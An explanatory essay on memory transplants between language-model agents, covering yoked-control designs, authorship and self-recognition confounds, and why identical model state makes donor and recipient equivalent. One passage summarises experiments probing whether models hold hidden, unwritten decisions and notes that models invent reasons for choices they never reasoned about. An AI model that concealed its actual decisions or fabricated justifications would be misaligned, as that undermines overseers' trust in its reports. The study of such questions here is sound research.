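# Self-recognition of authored text as a confound in memory transplants between AI agents

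## Agents with memory and the idea of a memory transplant

In a memory transplant experiment, a researcher copies the stored memories of one AI agent, the donor, and gives them to another, the recipient. The experiment tests how an agent's past affects its behavior, and whether a history has the same effect on an agent that only received it as on the agent that made it. These agents run on large language models, programs trained to continue text, and nearly everything they keep from one day to the next is also text, so anyone with access to the files can copy it. But the recipient did not write the memories it reads, which complicates the comparison with the donor.

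### How an agent keeps a past

A language model by itself retains nothing between requests. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls it a stateless inference engine that maps a prompt to a response. A developer creates an agent by putting the model inside a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting that accumulates state.

That state can be stored in several places. Training sets the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold its general knowledge and habits. If the agent's experience doesn't change them, the weights are called frozen, and the agent's past affects it only through the text it reads. The persona prompt is a fixed set of instructions that gives the agent its character. The conversation history records the current session, including the user's messages, the model's replies, its calls to outside tools and their results. The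 persona prompt and history make up most of the context, which is the text, limited in length, that the model reads before each response. The memory store is outside the context, in files or a database that the agent writes to and rereads in later sessions. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in humans and machines, makes much the same distinction between parametric memory in the weights, working memory in the context and explicit memory in external storage.

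*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social world in which fifty agents, all running on the same model, post and send messages to one another. Each agent has a fixed persona prompt and a memory, and it decides when to write to that memory. At set times the researchers save a copy of every agent's persona, memory store and conversation history. Because these components are separate, the researchers can exchange one and keep the rest. Transplants done this way made recipients more like their donors.

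*Memory tool*, from Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the calls that save and retrieve a memory entry. For example, a user might ask a customer-service agent to remember that Acme Corp, a customer, prefers email follow-ups. The model responds with a structured request to create a file, such as "acme.txt", containing that preference. The developer's application creates the file in its own storage and confirms that it has done so. A week later, a new conversation starts with an empty history. The system prompt, which is the developer's text at the start of the context, instructs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. The model requests the list of files and then the file, and the application returns the saved line with a header and line numbers. The preference is now in the context, so the model can suggest an email when the user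 wants to follow up with Acme.

The line comes back as the result of a tool call, outside the model's own turn, and the documented format doesn't name its author. Almost nothing except the instruction's phrase "your memory directory" presents it as something the model wrote. If another agent's file were in the same folder, the context would look the same.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the cycle into two equations:

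$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, reads the relevant part *R* of its memory *M* and, given its goals *g*, takes an action *a*. The policy π, which maps situations to actions, is the language model with weights θ. The operation *U* then rewrites the memory based on the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. The agent's actions therefore shape its memory, which in turn shapes its later actions. Du warns that, because of this loop, one bad entry can spoil many later steps. The loop also means that a transplanted memory store is never a neutral log of events, because the donor's own decisions have shaped its contents throughout.

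### Events or choices

Stored text can change an agent's behavior considerably. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories that expressed a disposition, such as impatience or cost-consciousness. They then looked at the settings the models chose when calling outside tools for tasks where the disposition was irrelevant. The settings got worse at rates between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories, and the effect appeared in every model. The memories came with the benchmark and did not reflect the models' own earlier choices, so content alone can be enough to change behavior.

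Memory can also outlast the instructions under which an agent wrote it. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced an agent's self-description, which called for careful, bounded answers, with one that called for quick, decisive ones, let memories build up, and then restored the original. On a score for decisive style, the unaltered agent got 2.0 and the altered agent with its memories got 7.0. Restoring the original text lowered the score only to 5.4, so 68 percent of the shift remained. The test was small, with five tasks on an older model (GPT-4.1 mini) and a second model as judge. The simulated users had also repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence during the memory phase, so the restored agent may simply have followed the preferences recorded in its memories.

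A memory transplant is meant to help determine whether an agent's values shifted over weeks because of the events it recorded or because it chose the actions among them. For example, an agent that decides on refunds might grow stricter over six weeks, with a memory store that holds notes about both fraudulent claims and the refusals it issued. The fraud might have made any agent stricter, regardless of who had handled the cases. Or the agent might have grown stricter because it had already turned down forty customers, and each new refusal added to the record that supported the next. The agent's own logs can't be used to separate these explanations, because the agent both experienced the events and chose the actions. A second agent that receives the history without having made the choices would make it possible to separate them, at least in principle.

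### The yoked comparison

Experimental psychology had a design for this well before language models. In a yoked comparison, one subject's choices determine events, and a second subject undergoes the same events without choosing them. The classic example is Seligman and Maier's *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967).

The researchers strapped two groups of dogs into a harness and gave each dog 64 electric shocks. Dogs in the Escape group learned to end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the yoked group received shocks of matching length, but their panel did nothing. A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box where jumping over a barrier ended or prevented a shock. A third group had the same ten trials without going through the harness stage.

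| Dogs | Shock in the harness | Mean time to jump | Dogs that failed nine or more of ten trials | Counterpart in a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Panel press ended it | 27.0 seconds | 0% | Donor |
| Yoked | Same lengths, panel had no effect | 48.2 seconds | 75% | Recipient |
| Normal control | None | 25.9 seconds | 12.5% | Agent with blank memory |

Each group had only eight dogs, but the pattern is clear. The Escape group, which could control the shocks, did about as well as the dogs that had never been shocked. The yoked group received the same shocks as the Escape group but could not control them, and that lack of control explains its failures.

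All three groups are necessary. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, criticize many later studies for leaving out the animals with control and comparing only uncontrollable stress with no stress, which cannot show whether control matters. They list effects of shock, such as a weaker preference for sugar water, that are the same with or without control. The equivalent error with agents would be to compare a recipient with a blank agent and attribute the difference to choice. That comparison shows how the history affects an agent that did not make it. Showing the effect of choice requires comparing the recipient with the donor.

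The events must also match, and agents seem to be better subjects than animals for this. The yoking in Seligman and Maier's 1967 experiment was looser than its reputation suggests. They set the length of each shock to the Escape group's average on that trial, so no dog was matched to a particular partner. In the later version with rats, each yoked animal received exactly the same shocks as its partner. No two dogs are alike, but a researcher working with agents can copy a history character for character and run donor and recipient on the same model.

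In the dog experiment, the researchers thought for decades that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. Baratta and colleagues now hold the reverse. Based on later brain research, mostly in rats, they argue that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself and that animals with control learn something that prevents it. Their account changes the explanation but not the observed difference between the groups. A yoked comparison can establish that two groups differ, but not which group's experience caused the difference. When a donor and a recipient behave differently, the cause may be something that choosing did to the donor, or something about receiving a memory that affects only the recipient.

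The analogy between dogs and agents fails here. The yoked dog felt the shocks itself and received no account of another dog's panel presses. A recipient agent experiences none of the donor's events, but reads the donor's own account of them, including its decisions and often the reasons for them.

### Whose text the recipient reads

Text is on-policy if the model itself generated it in the given context, and off-policy otherwise. A sentence that a model wrote last week under a different persona prompt is therefore off-policy when someone pastes it into today's conversation. A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. Attribution is how the context identifies a text's author, either through a label ("notes from another agent") or through the turn in which the text appears. A prefill is the standard example of false attribution. Self-recognition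 is a model's ability to tell text it generated from text generated by others, and it can show in what the model reports when asked or only in how it behaves. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate or choose its own text above other text of equal quality.

How far these matter in a transplant depends on what the researcher copies. One extreme is to copy the raw transcript. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes in the recorded traces of an agent's run its instructions, searches, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, intermediate claims, messages, actions and final responses. Such a transcript preserves events in detail, but it also contains more of the donor's own prose than anything else the researcher could copy. If the researcher loads it as the recipient's conversation history, every reply by the donor becomes a prefill. Pasting it in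 as a document avoids that, but the context then presents the donor's words to the recipient as someone else's.

Self-written notes are shorter and more selective. OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the documentation of a software framework for personal agents, describes a curated file of lasting facts and decisions, more detailed daily notes, and session transcripts that the agent can search separately. All of it is readable text with "no hidden state", but anything the donor left out is lost. As Alisch and colleagues point out, an agent with an anxious persona would probably be more likely to record that others ignored it than a task-focused agent would be. The donor's character therefore affects both what its notes include and how they are phrased.

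Summaries sound least like the donor, especially when a separate process writes them. On Claude's developer platform, for example, the server can condense a conversation as it nears the context limit, which Anthropic calls compaction. But summaries lose accuracy. Du describes how repeated compression drops rare details first, so that an early order never to call the production database directly may survive one round of summarizing and vanish by the third. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents that kept rewriting their lessons could become less able to solve the problems the lessons came from, because each rewrite built on the errors of the last. A researcher who replaces a transcript with a summary to remove the donor's style therefore also changes the recorded events, and the match that the yoked comparison depends on is no longer exact.

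Memories can also be moved between agents outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises memories as files that developers can export and several agents can share, with a log of which agent and session each came from. OpenClaw can import the memory files of other coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code. It leaves out their raw transcripts and puts the imported notes in folders named after the source, so the file path alone may hint to the new agent that the notes came from elsewhere.

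Even without such a label, the recipient might find the phrasing foreign or the reasoning unlike its own, and give the notes less weight than the donor did. Or it might take the notes for its own and continue from them. Seligman and Maier did not have to consider whether the yoked dogs recognized the shocks as another dog's, because a shock has no author. In a memory transplant, the recipient may react to who wrote the text as well as to what it contains, so a difference between donor and recipient that looks like the effect of choice may come from authorship instead.

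## How recognized authorship can distort a transplant comparison

Let $Y_i(h_j)$ stand for the behavior of agent *i* given a history authored by agent *j*. The behavior can be any score a researcher wants to study, such as the share of refund requests an agent refuses. With a donor *d* and a recipient *r*, a transplant experiment yields $Y_d(h_d)$ for the donor with its own history and $Y_r(h_d)$ for the recipient with a copy of it. An agent with blank memory supplies a baseline, $Y_r(\varnothing)$. The simple estimate of the effect of choice is the difference between donor and recipient:

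$$Y_d(h_d) - Y_r(h_d)$$

The history is the same in both terms, but the donor also wrote it, so the difference need not come from choice alone.

### Two differences in one subtraction

Choice has an exact meaning in the literature on yoked comparisons. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, define control through two conditional probabilities. A subject controls an outcome *O* through a response *R* if and only if

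$$p(O \mid R) \neq p(O \mid \text{not } R)$$

The donor in the refund example had control in this sense, because refusing a claim made the customer less likely to get money. The recipient has no control over the same events, because they are already in the file and nothing it does can make them more or less likely.

When the two subscripts in $Y_i(h_j)$ match, the agent has both chosen the events and worded the record, and when they differ, it has done neither. Subtracting one score from the other therefore gives the combined effect of choice and wording and can't separate the two.

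A researcher could also hold the agent fixed and change the history. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), which examines agents whose underlying model changes between sessions, makes a similar comparison. It subtracts a model's score with its own earlier sessions from its score after taking over another model's, roughly $Y_r(h_d) - Y_r(h_r)$. Since two models can fare differently at the same tasks, one analysis keeps only the swaps in which both had succeeded and failed in the same earlier sessions. The steps each model took and the words it used can still differ.

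Swapping histories in both directions goes further. For two agents, the average advantage of having one's own history is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,Y_1(h_1) + Y_2(h_2) - Y_1(h_2) - Y_2(h_1)\,\right]$$

If agent 1 is stricter by a fixed amount whatever it reads, that amount cancels out. So does any fixed amount by which one history makes every reader stricter. The effects of choice and wording do not cancel, because both are present in the first two terms and absent from the last two.

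### A worked example

Consider agents whose weights also learn from experience, so that making a choice could leave a trace in the donor that no copied file contains. (With frozen weights and a shared model there is nowhere for such a trace to sit, which changes the problem.) Suppose the recipients' weights train on the copied record as well, so that donors and recipients have both learned from the events. A test then scores how far each agent's values have moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented:

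- Agents with blank memory average 0.05.
- Agents with their own memory average 0.45.
- Agents with transplanted memory average 0.25.

On the naive reading, the events raised the score by 0.20, from 0.05 to 0.25, and having chosen them added the other 0.20.

Now suppose that choice does nothing at all. Half the recipients recognize that they did not write the memories and ignore them, so they score 0.05, like blank agents. The other half take the memories as their own and score 0.45, like donors. The recipients' average is

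$$0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.25$$

which is exactly the figure that seemed to show an effect of choice.

Medical trials have this problem when patients don't take their assigned drug. If half the patients assigned to a drug never take it, a comparison of the assigned groups shows about half the drug's effect. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* lists nonadherence as a source of systematic error, along with performance bias, which trialists can address by keeping participants unaware of their assigned treatment. A recipient that recognizes foreign text is no longer blinded, like a patient who has worked out which pill is the placebo.

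Individual scores would help somewhat. If half the recipients ignored the memories, the scores would form two clusters, at 0.05 and 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If choice explained the gap and the recipients were otherwise alike, all the scores would be near 0.25. But the scores would also all be near 0.25 if every recipient gave foreign memories half the weight it would give its own, so individual scores could not distinguish this explanation from choice.

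### The two missing cells

An agent may have made the decisions in its record, written the record, done both, or done neither. The transplant comparison covers only the last two cases. Covering the others would require an agent that made the decisions but has a record in someone else's words, and an agent that made no decisions but wrote up the events itself.

| Events | Wording of the record | Observed | If wording explains everything | If choice explains everything |
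|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Own | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chosen | Foreign | Missing | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Unchosen | Own | Missing | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Unchosen | Foreign | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Either missing cell could distinguish the two explanations, which predict the same results for both observed cells. Testing more donors and recipients of the usual kind would only make the estimates of 0.45 and 0.25 more precise. Filling the missing cells requires new procedures, which are difficult in their own way because rewriting a record can change its contents.

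One extra cell would be informative. If agents with chosen events and foreign wording scored 0.40, then rewording would have lowered the donors' score by 0.05, and choice would add 0.15 among agents reading foreign text. It might add a different amount among agents reading their own. Perhaps having made a decision matters only if the agent can recognize its own account of it. Both missing cells would then be 0.25, because removing either choice or the agent's own wording would remove the whole effect. If either were enough alone, both cells would be 0.45. In both of these cases, the 0.20 can't be divided between choice and wording, and it takes all four cells to find that out.

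### Discounting, deference and spread

The direction of the error depends on what a recipient does with text it recognizes as foreign. Let *b* be the blank score, *m* the effect of the record on an agent that treats it as its own, and *c* the additional effect of having chosen. Let *w* be the weight a recipient gives the foreign record, with 1 meaning the weight it would give its own. If these effects simply add, the donor scores $b + m + c$ and the recipient scores $b + wm$. The naive estimate is then

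$$Y_d(h_d) - Y_r(h_d) = c + (1 - w)\,m$$

The second term is the bias. In the worked example, *b* is 0.05, $m + c$ is 0.40, and $wm$ is 0.20, so each assumed value of *w* implies a different effect of choice.

| Weight given to foreign memories (*w*) | Effect of the record (*m*) | True effect of choice (*c*) | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
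| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Discounting means a weight below 1. The recipient treats the memories as less reliable or less relevant than its own, so it changes less than the record alone would have changed it, and choice looks more important as a result. The events also look weaker, because the gap between the recipient and the blank agent shrinks from *m* to *wm*. If the discounting is strong enough, even the sign of choice's estimated effect can be wrong. In the first row of the table, choosing protected the donors against change, much as control protected Seligman and Maier's dogs, yet the experiment appears to show the opposite.

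A low score may also mean that the recipient never found the relevant entries or misread them, rather than discounted them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), a study of memory stores that pass from one model to another, advises developers to establish whether information was lost in writing, retrieval or reading before they try to fix the problem. The donor and recipient use the same file, so any losses from writing affect both. Retrieval can still differ, for instance if the donor searches for "chargeback" because it filed its notes under that word and the recipient searches for "fraud." This difference inflates the apparent effect of choice just as discounting does, even if the recipient hasn't recognized who wrote the notes.

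Deference is the opposite reaction, with a weight above 1. A recipient might treat another agent's notes as advice from a colleague who has already done the job, and follow them more closely than its own tentative remarks. Suppose choice actually adds 0.20 to the score and the record adds another 0.20, but recipients give the record double weight. They then score 0.45, the same as the donors, and a researcher would conclude that choice has no effect. Stronger deference would raise recipients' scores above the donors' and make choosing look protective.

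The third distortion is added variability. Some recipients may discount the memories while others defer to them, or one recipient may do both on different days. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* divides unwanted variation into systematic error, which produces bias, and random error, which produces variance. If discounting and deference balance, the average score is right but individual scores vary more. Doubling their standard deviation quadruples the number of agents an experiment needs for the same precision, so a small experiment could miss a real effect of choice.

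The size of this spread in practice is mostly unknown, but Alisch and colleagues provide one measurement. They gave a single authoritarian agent's memory store to twenty recipients that kept their own personas. The shift had a standard deviation of 0.043 across recipients, roughly a tenth of the average shift. If half the recipients had ignored the memories and half had absorbed them fully, the standard deviation would have been about as large as the average shift. It therefore seems unlikely that a large minority rejected the memories entirely, but all the recipients may have discounted them by a similar amount. The reverse transplants, which put twenty different memory stores into the authoritarian agent, varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.075. All twenty pairs shared one authoritarian donor and one model, and Alisch and colleagues say that variation among donors still needs to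 be tested.

### Church's argument: bias without recognition

Differences between subjects can bias a comparison as well as add noise. The psychologist R. M. Church argued this about yoked designs in *Systematic Effect of Random Error in the Yoked Control Design* (1964), and his argument does not depend on recognition. *Learned helplessness in chickens* (Job, 1987) explains how it applies to experiments like Seligman and Maier's.

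Suppose that half the animals are sensitive to shock, and that only long shocks to a sensitive animal do lasting harm. A sensitive animal with control is highly motivated to escape, so it ends each shock quickly and its yoked partner also receives short shocks. An insensitive animal with control responds more slowly, so its partner receives long shocks. No animal with control is harmed, because the sensitive ones end their shocks quickly. With random pairing, however, a quarter of the yoked animals are sensitive and have insensitive partners, so they receive long shocks and are harmed. The yoked group ends up worse off on average even if control itself has no effect.

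Church's second argument was that a single animal's sensitivity to shock can change over time. An animal with control can end a shock faster when it is especially sensitive, but its yoked partner may receive a long shock during one of its own sensitive moments and be unable to end it.

The same thing can happen with agents, and it can reproduce the worked example exactly. Suppose half of all refund agents are suspicious and half are trusting. The suspicious ones investigate claims and uncover fraud, so their histories are full of it, while the trusting ones record almost none. Suppose also that only suspicious agents with fraud-filled histories change their values, by 0.80. Half the donors are suspicious and have such histories, so donors average $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.45$. If the researcher assigns histories at random, only a quarter of the recipients are suspicious and have such histories,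 so recipients average $0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.25$. The difference arises without any agent recognizing or discounting a history, and choice affects only which agents have which histories.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Suspicious agents might demand receipts and deter fraudsters, so that only trusting agents have fraud-filled histories. Then a quarter of the recipients, but none of the donors, would be suspicious agents with a history of fraud, and recipients would change more than donors. If an agent's change is the product of its sensitivity *s* and the severity *e* of its history, and recipients are paired with histories at random, the donors' average change minus the recipients' equals the covariance of *s* and *e* among donors. Swapping histories in both directions does not remove this bias, because it comes from how agents are matched to their own histories.

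Maier and Seligman argue in a footnote that Church's critique concerns yoked animals used as a control group, whereas in helplessness experiments the yoked animals are the experimental group. In a transplant the recipient is the control, so their reply to Church does not cover transplant comparisons.

Renaming the groups also leaves the mismatch in place, because the yoked animals still receive shocks timed by another animal's behavior. C. G. Costello made this argument against the helplessness experiments in 1978.

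Job tested Costello's version with day-old chickens, yoking two birds to each bird that had control. Both yoked birds received identical shocks, so if some feature of the shock pattern caused the harm, their later performance should have correlated. The correlation in escape times was only 0.02, although nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The stronger result was that 16 of the 18 yoked birds showed the effect, whereas even on generous assumptions the bias should appear in about half of them. Job concludes that Costello's explanation fails for these birds, but that Church's original argument stands and the argument about moment-to-moment changes remains untested.

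Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, concluded that bias accounted for the difference in learning between rabbits that could avoid a shock by blinking and their yoked partners. The three experiments used 228 rabbits and included matching the animals before pairing them, yoking several to one partner and yoking animals to themselves. Together with Job's results in chickens, this suggests that the size of the bias varies from one procedure to another, so finding no bias in one transplant experiment would not rule it out in the next.

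Another reply is to choose a measure on which the bias cannot produce the same result as the real effect. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, studied rats with severed spinal cords, in which a shock to the leg whenever it hung down made the leg flex. Even without learning, a rat with control would hold its leg down for less time than its yoked partner, because every shock arrives exactly when the first rat's leg has dropped. Grau and colleagues therefore measured how long each flexion lasted. If the response were purely mechanical, flexions should be no longer in the rat with control, and perhaps shorter. They also adjusted the shocks so that all rats began with equal flexion force. Flexions grew longer only in the rats with control, which is good evidence of learning, though under very intense shock those rats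 behaved mechanically.

Researchers can also remove lasting differences between subjects by using the same subject twice. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, gave mice a lever on which every eighth press brought a shock, then a second lever with shocks at the same times as before, whatever the mouse did. The mice's suppression of pressing depended on whether their presses caused the shocks. But the same mouse can be more sensitive five minutes later, so Church's second argument still applies.

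Donor and recipient agents can start as exact copies, but if their weights change as they learn, they soon diverge. By day twenty, nineteen days of the donor's own decisions have shaped the weights it uses to make choices, and the day's events suit the donor as it is by then. The recipient reaches those events with weights shaped by reading the record of the earlier days.

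## When donor and recipient run on the same model

Donor and recipient have far fewer ways to differ when they run on the same model with frozen weights. If the recipient also gets everything the donor reads, they are the same system in the same state. Having made the choices can then affect the donor only through the record, which the recipient also has.

### The identical-state argument

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. A decoder then picks one, often by a weighted random draw. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, express a whole response in essentially this form:

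$$y = D\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid c),\ \rho\big)$$

Here *c* is the context, θ the weights, *D* the decoder and ρ the state of the random number generator. Fixing all four, along with the numerical details of the hardware and software, fixes the response. The argument about transplants then takes five steps:

1. The donor's experience leaves θ unchanged, because the weights are frozen.
2. The recipient runs on the same model with the same decoder settings.
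3. The researcher gives the recipient the donor's entire context, including the persona prompt, tool definitions, conversation history and retrieved memories, in the same order and the same turns.
4. Both agents therefore assign the same probabilities to the next token.
5. The chosen token joins the context. Wherever the two agents have drawn the same tokens so far, their contexts still match and step 4 applies again, so every possible response is equally likely from either agent.

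$Y_d(h_d)$ and $Y_r(h_d)$ therefore have the same distribution, and the expected difference between donor and recipient is zero. The equation has no term for who made the earlier decisions, so an agent that has refused forty refund claims and a copy that has just received that agent's memory file will refuse the forty-first with the same probability.

Recognition also stops being a confound. The recipient may treat one of the notes as unlike its own writing, but the donor is just as likely to do so on rereading it. Any discount applies equally to both agents, so the bias from discounting disappears along with the effect of choice.

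Apart from rounding, a donor in the middle of a session holds nothing that a recipient with a copy of its context lacks. The server does store intermediate results, known as keys and values, for the tokens it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. But these results come from the context and the weights, which donor and recipient share, so the server can recompute them from the copy.

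### Sampling and rounding

Rounding matters more than one might expect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports a test in which models worked through eighty episodes of tool use. The decoder always chose the most likely token, which removed random sampling. When the server recomputed everything, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten configurations. This is a very direct check of the identical-state argument.

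Reusing the stored keys and values did not always produce the same output as recomputing them. Reuse can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally the most likely token. In an agent, one changed token can alter a tool call and everything after it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reused and recomputed paths diverged in 37.4 percent of episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5 percent with 4-bit weights.

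If the donor continues its session while the recipient is newly loaded, the donor will use stored results and the recipient will start from recomputed ones, so the comparison will include this difference. In a separate test on school mathematics, switching between stored and recomputed results turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy, so the difference probably adds noise rather than bias. Restoring both agents from saved files, with reuse of stored results switched off, avoids the problem.

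Sampling can still make a donor and recipient on the same model behave differently. Alisch and colleagues started ten worlds from identical conditions, and the worlds differed only because of sampling and the resulting timing of the agents' turns. A researcher therefore needs to know how much several runs of the donor differ from one another before interpreting a difference between donor and recipient.

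### A choice that nobody wrote down

People can make a decision, tell no one, and still act on it the next day. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether a donor also keeps decisions that are not written in its transcript, using two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

Each model saw ten numbered options, each with a two-digit value, and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimental software wrote that reply and the answers to five later yes-or-no questions, so the transcript was the same in every run. At six points in the game, Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen, each time starting from a fresh copy of the saved state, and read off the probability of each possible answer instead of sampling one.

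| What the context contained | Later answers |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly | Spread over the ten options |
| A statement that the secret choice was option 8 | About 99.9% of the probability on option 8 |
| A choice that sampling had picked, written into the history | Preference followed that choice in about 99% of branches |

When Shkolnikov asked for the value of the stated option instead of its number, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. Answers to repeated questions also varied when the context contained no choice, but almost never when it contained one.

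The identical-state argument already rules out a secret choice that varies between runs, because every run had the same transcript. It does not rule out a model that settles on option 3 whenever it reads this prompt, but the spread of answers is evidence against that. The other two conditions show how completely a written choice determines the answer. The models followed a choice about equally well whether sampling had picked it from their own probabilities or Shkolnikov had dictated it. That fits the argument, though recalling a number is very different from a lasting change in values.

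The models also gave reasons for a choice once it was in their history, even though no reason had preceded it. A donor that explains last week's refusal may likewise be making up the explanation from the record. If so, a recipient with the same record could explain the refusal equally well.

Older models gave similar results. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told seventeen models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had a number in mind and answered honestly, its rates of answering yes would add up to 1. For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, at 1.085, but its total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty, so it probably wasn't holding a number either.

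### What breaks the identity

Real transplants rarely meet all the conditions, and failing to meet one can introduce an authorship difference, a choice difference or both. An authorship difference means that the stored words are less like what the recipient would write in its own context, or that the context credits them to someone else. A choice difference means the donor retains something from having made the decisions, and the recipient lacks it.

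| What differs | Authorship difference | Choice difference |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights of two different models | Yes | No, but the decisions suit the donor better |
| Persona prompt | Likely | No, but the decisions suit the donor better |
| Hidden reasoning that only the donor still has | Usually slight | Yes |
| Part of the memory or conversation | If labels, turns or surrounding text change | If the missing part records decisions or reasons |
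| Weights that only the donor's experience has updated | Yes | Yes |

Different models have different habits of phrasing, so a swap between them creates an authorship difference even if the text is copied exactly. It does not create a choice difference in the strict sense, because frozen weights hold no trace of the donor's six weeks of refund decisions. Those decisions still came from the donor's tendencies and may not suit the recipient's, and Church's argument rests on this kind of mismatch. Text from another model does not necessarily have less influence, either. In *New Model, Old Habits*, a 27-billion-parameter model that took over the history of a 4-billion-parameter model mentioned budgets and verification almost as rarely as the smaller model did.

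When donor and recipient share weights but have different persona prompts, a recipient given the donor's whole memory is identical to the donor with its persona prompt replaced. Behavior then depends only on the persona *p* and the history *h*, so one can write it as $Y(p, h)$ without referring to the agent's identity. The authorship difference arises because notes written under a cautious persona may be improbable under a brash one, though this doesn't establish that a model recognizes the mismatch.

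#### Reasoning that the record leaves out

Many models write out private reasoning before they reply. If the donor still has that reasoning and the recipient gets only the visible replies, the recipient lacks some of the donor's plans and reasons. The resulting difference in their choices is real and can be large.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a result that applies here. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and tells the player where each guessed letter occurs. Suppose the visible conversation so far is compatible with both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses "j". The right reply depends on the secret, but a host that reads only the visible conversation has the same reply probabilities whichever word is the secret, so it cannot be reliably correct for both.

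Baldelli and colleagues then had four models host the game, stopped it after four turns, and asked each model about several words that would fit. Models confirmed their own word and no other in 2 to 12 percent of games when their earlier reasoning was deleted, and in 82 to 98 percent when it was kept. The benefit varied more between models when they played patients with a secret illness, and one model managed only 16 percent with its reasoning intact.

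If the researcher copied only the visible transcripts, two donors with identical transcripts but different private plans would produce identical recipients. But the donor may have lost its reasoning too. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models released before GPT-5.6 did not see their reasoning from earlier turns by default, so by the next turn a donor running on one of them could see no more of that reasoning than a recipient could. The GPT-5.6 models do see their earlier reasoning by default, but a model from another family cannot reuse it.

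*Preserved thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a stricter rule for the newer Claude models it covers. A stored block of reasoning is tied to the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message, and if any of these changes, the server may reject the request or drop the block. Reasoning from some models also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. A researcher who gives the recipient a new persona prompt may therefore unintentionally remove the donor's reasoning, adding a difference in choices to the difference in authorship. Removing the reasoning from the donor as well would make the two comparable again.

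A model's visible text can reveal some of what it kept private. In an example from *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the secret word "lighthouse" in its context and wrote a story about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to a great lens. A guesser got the word in the first round. A recipient given a donor's verbatim replies might pick up similar traces of an unstated plan, but a summary could easily lose those traces.

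#### Partial copies and weights that learn

A memory store, even a complete one, is only part of the context. Hydari and Iqbal note that retrieval, prompt assembly and the set of available tools, among other things, can change what the model reads. When that happens, the model call has not really been repeated, even if the random seed is fixed. They propose saving the finished context and replaying it.

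How the donor and recipient differ depends on what context is missing or moved. If the recipient gets the refund agent's notes but not the conversation in which it promised never to make exceptions, the donor has a commitment that the recipient lacks. If the conversation is pasted in as a document, the recipient has the same decisions and only their attribution changes. A simple precaution is to test both agents in new sessions with only the memory store. The donor then loses the conversation too, and the two agents are identical again, provided they retrieve the same entries.

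As in the worked example, if training changes the donor's weights, they may hold traces of its decisions that the file lacks. Reinforcement learning, for instance, makes actions that earned a reward more likely. Such training might also have changed how the donor writes, in which case the donor would differ from the recipient in both its writing and these traces.

The same logic applies to training as to responses. Suppose the recipient starts with the donor's original weights, and the researcher applies the same updates to the same actions and rewards in the same order. The recipient then ends up with the same weights as the donor, apart from numerical noise, because the update formula has no term for who acted. The two end up with different weights if acting and reading train them differently, for example if rewards reinforce the donor's actions while the recipient only learns to predict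 the text. This conclusion follows from how training works, not from a transplant experiment. So even in agents that learn, an apparent effect of having chosen the actions may be an effect of the training method.

### Are same-model transplants trivial?

If the result of a perfect transplant is known in advance, there is little point in using one to compare the donor's score with the recipient's. When both have the same weights and context, the difference between their scores cannot reveal an effect of having chosen, however many agents the researcher tests. At most, a difference larger than the usual variation between runs of the donor would show that the copying had failed somewhere, perhaps through a missing file or a changed label.

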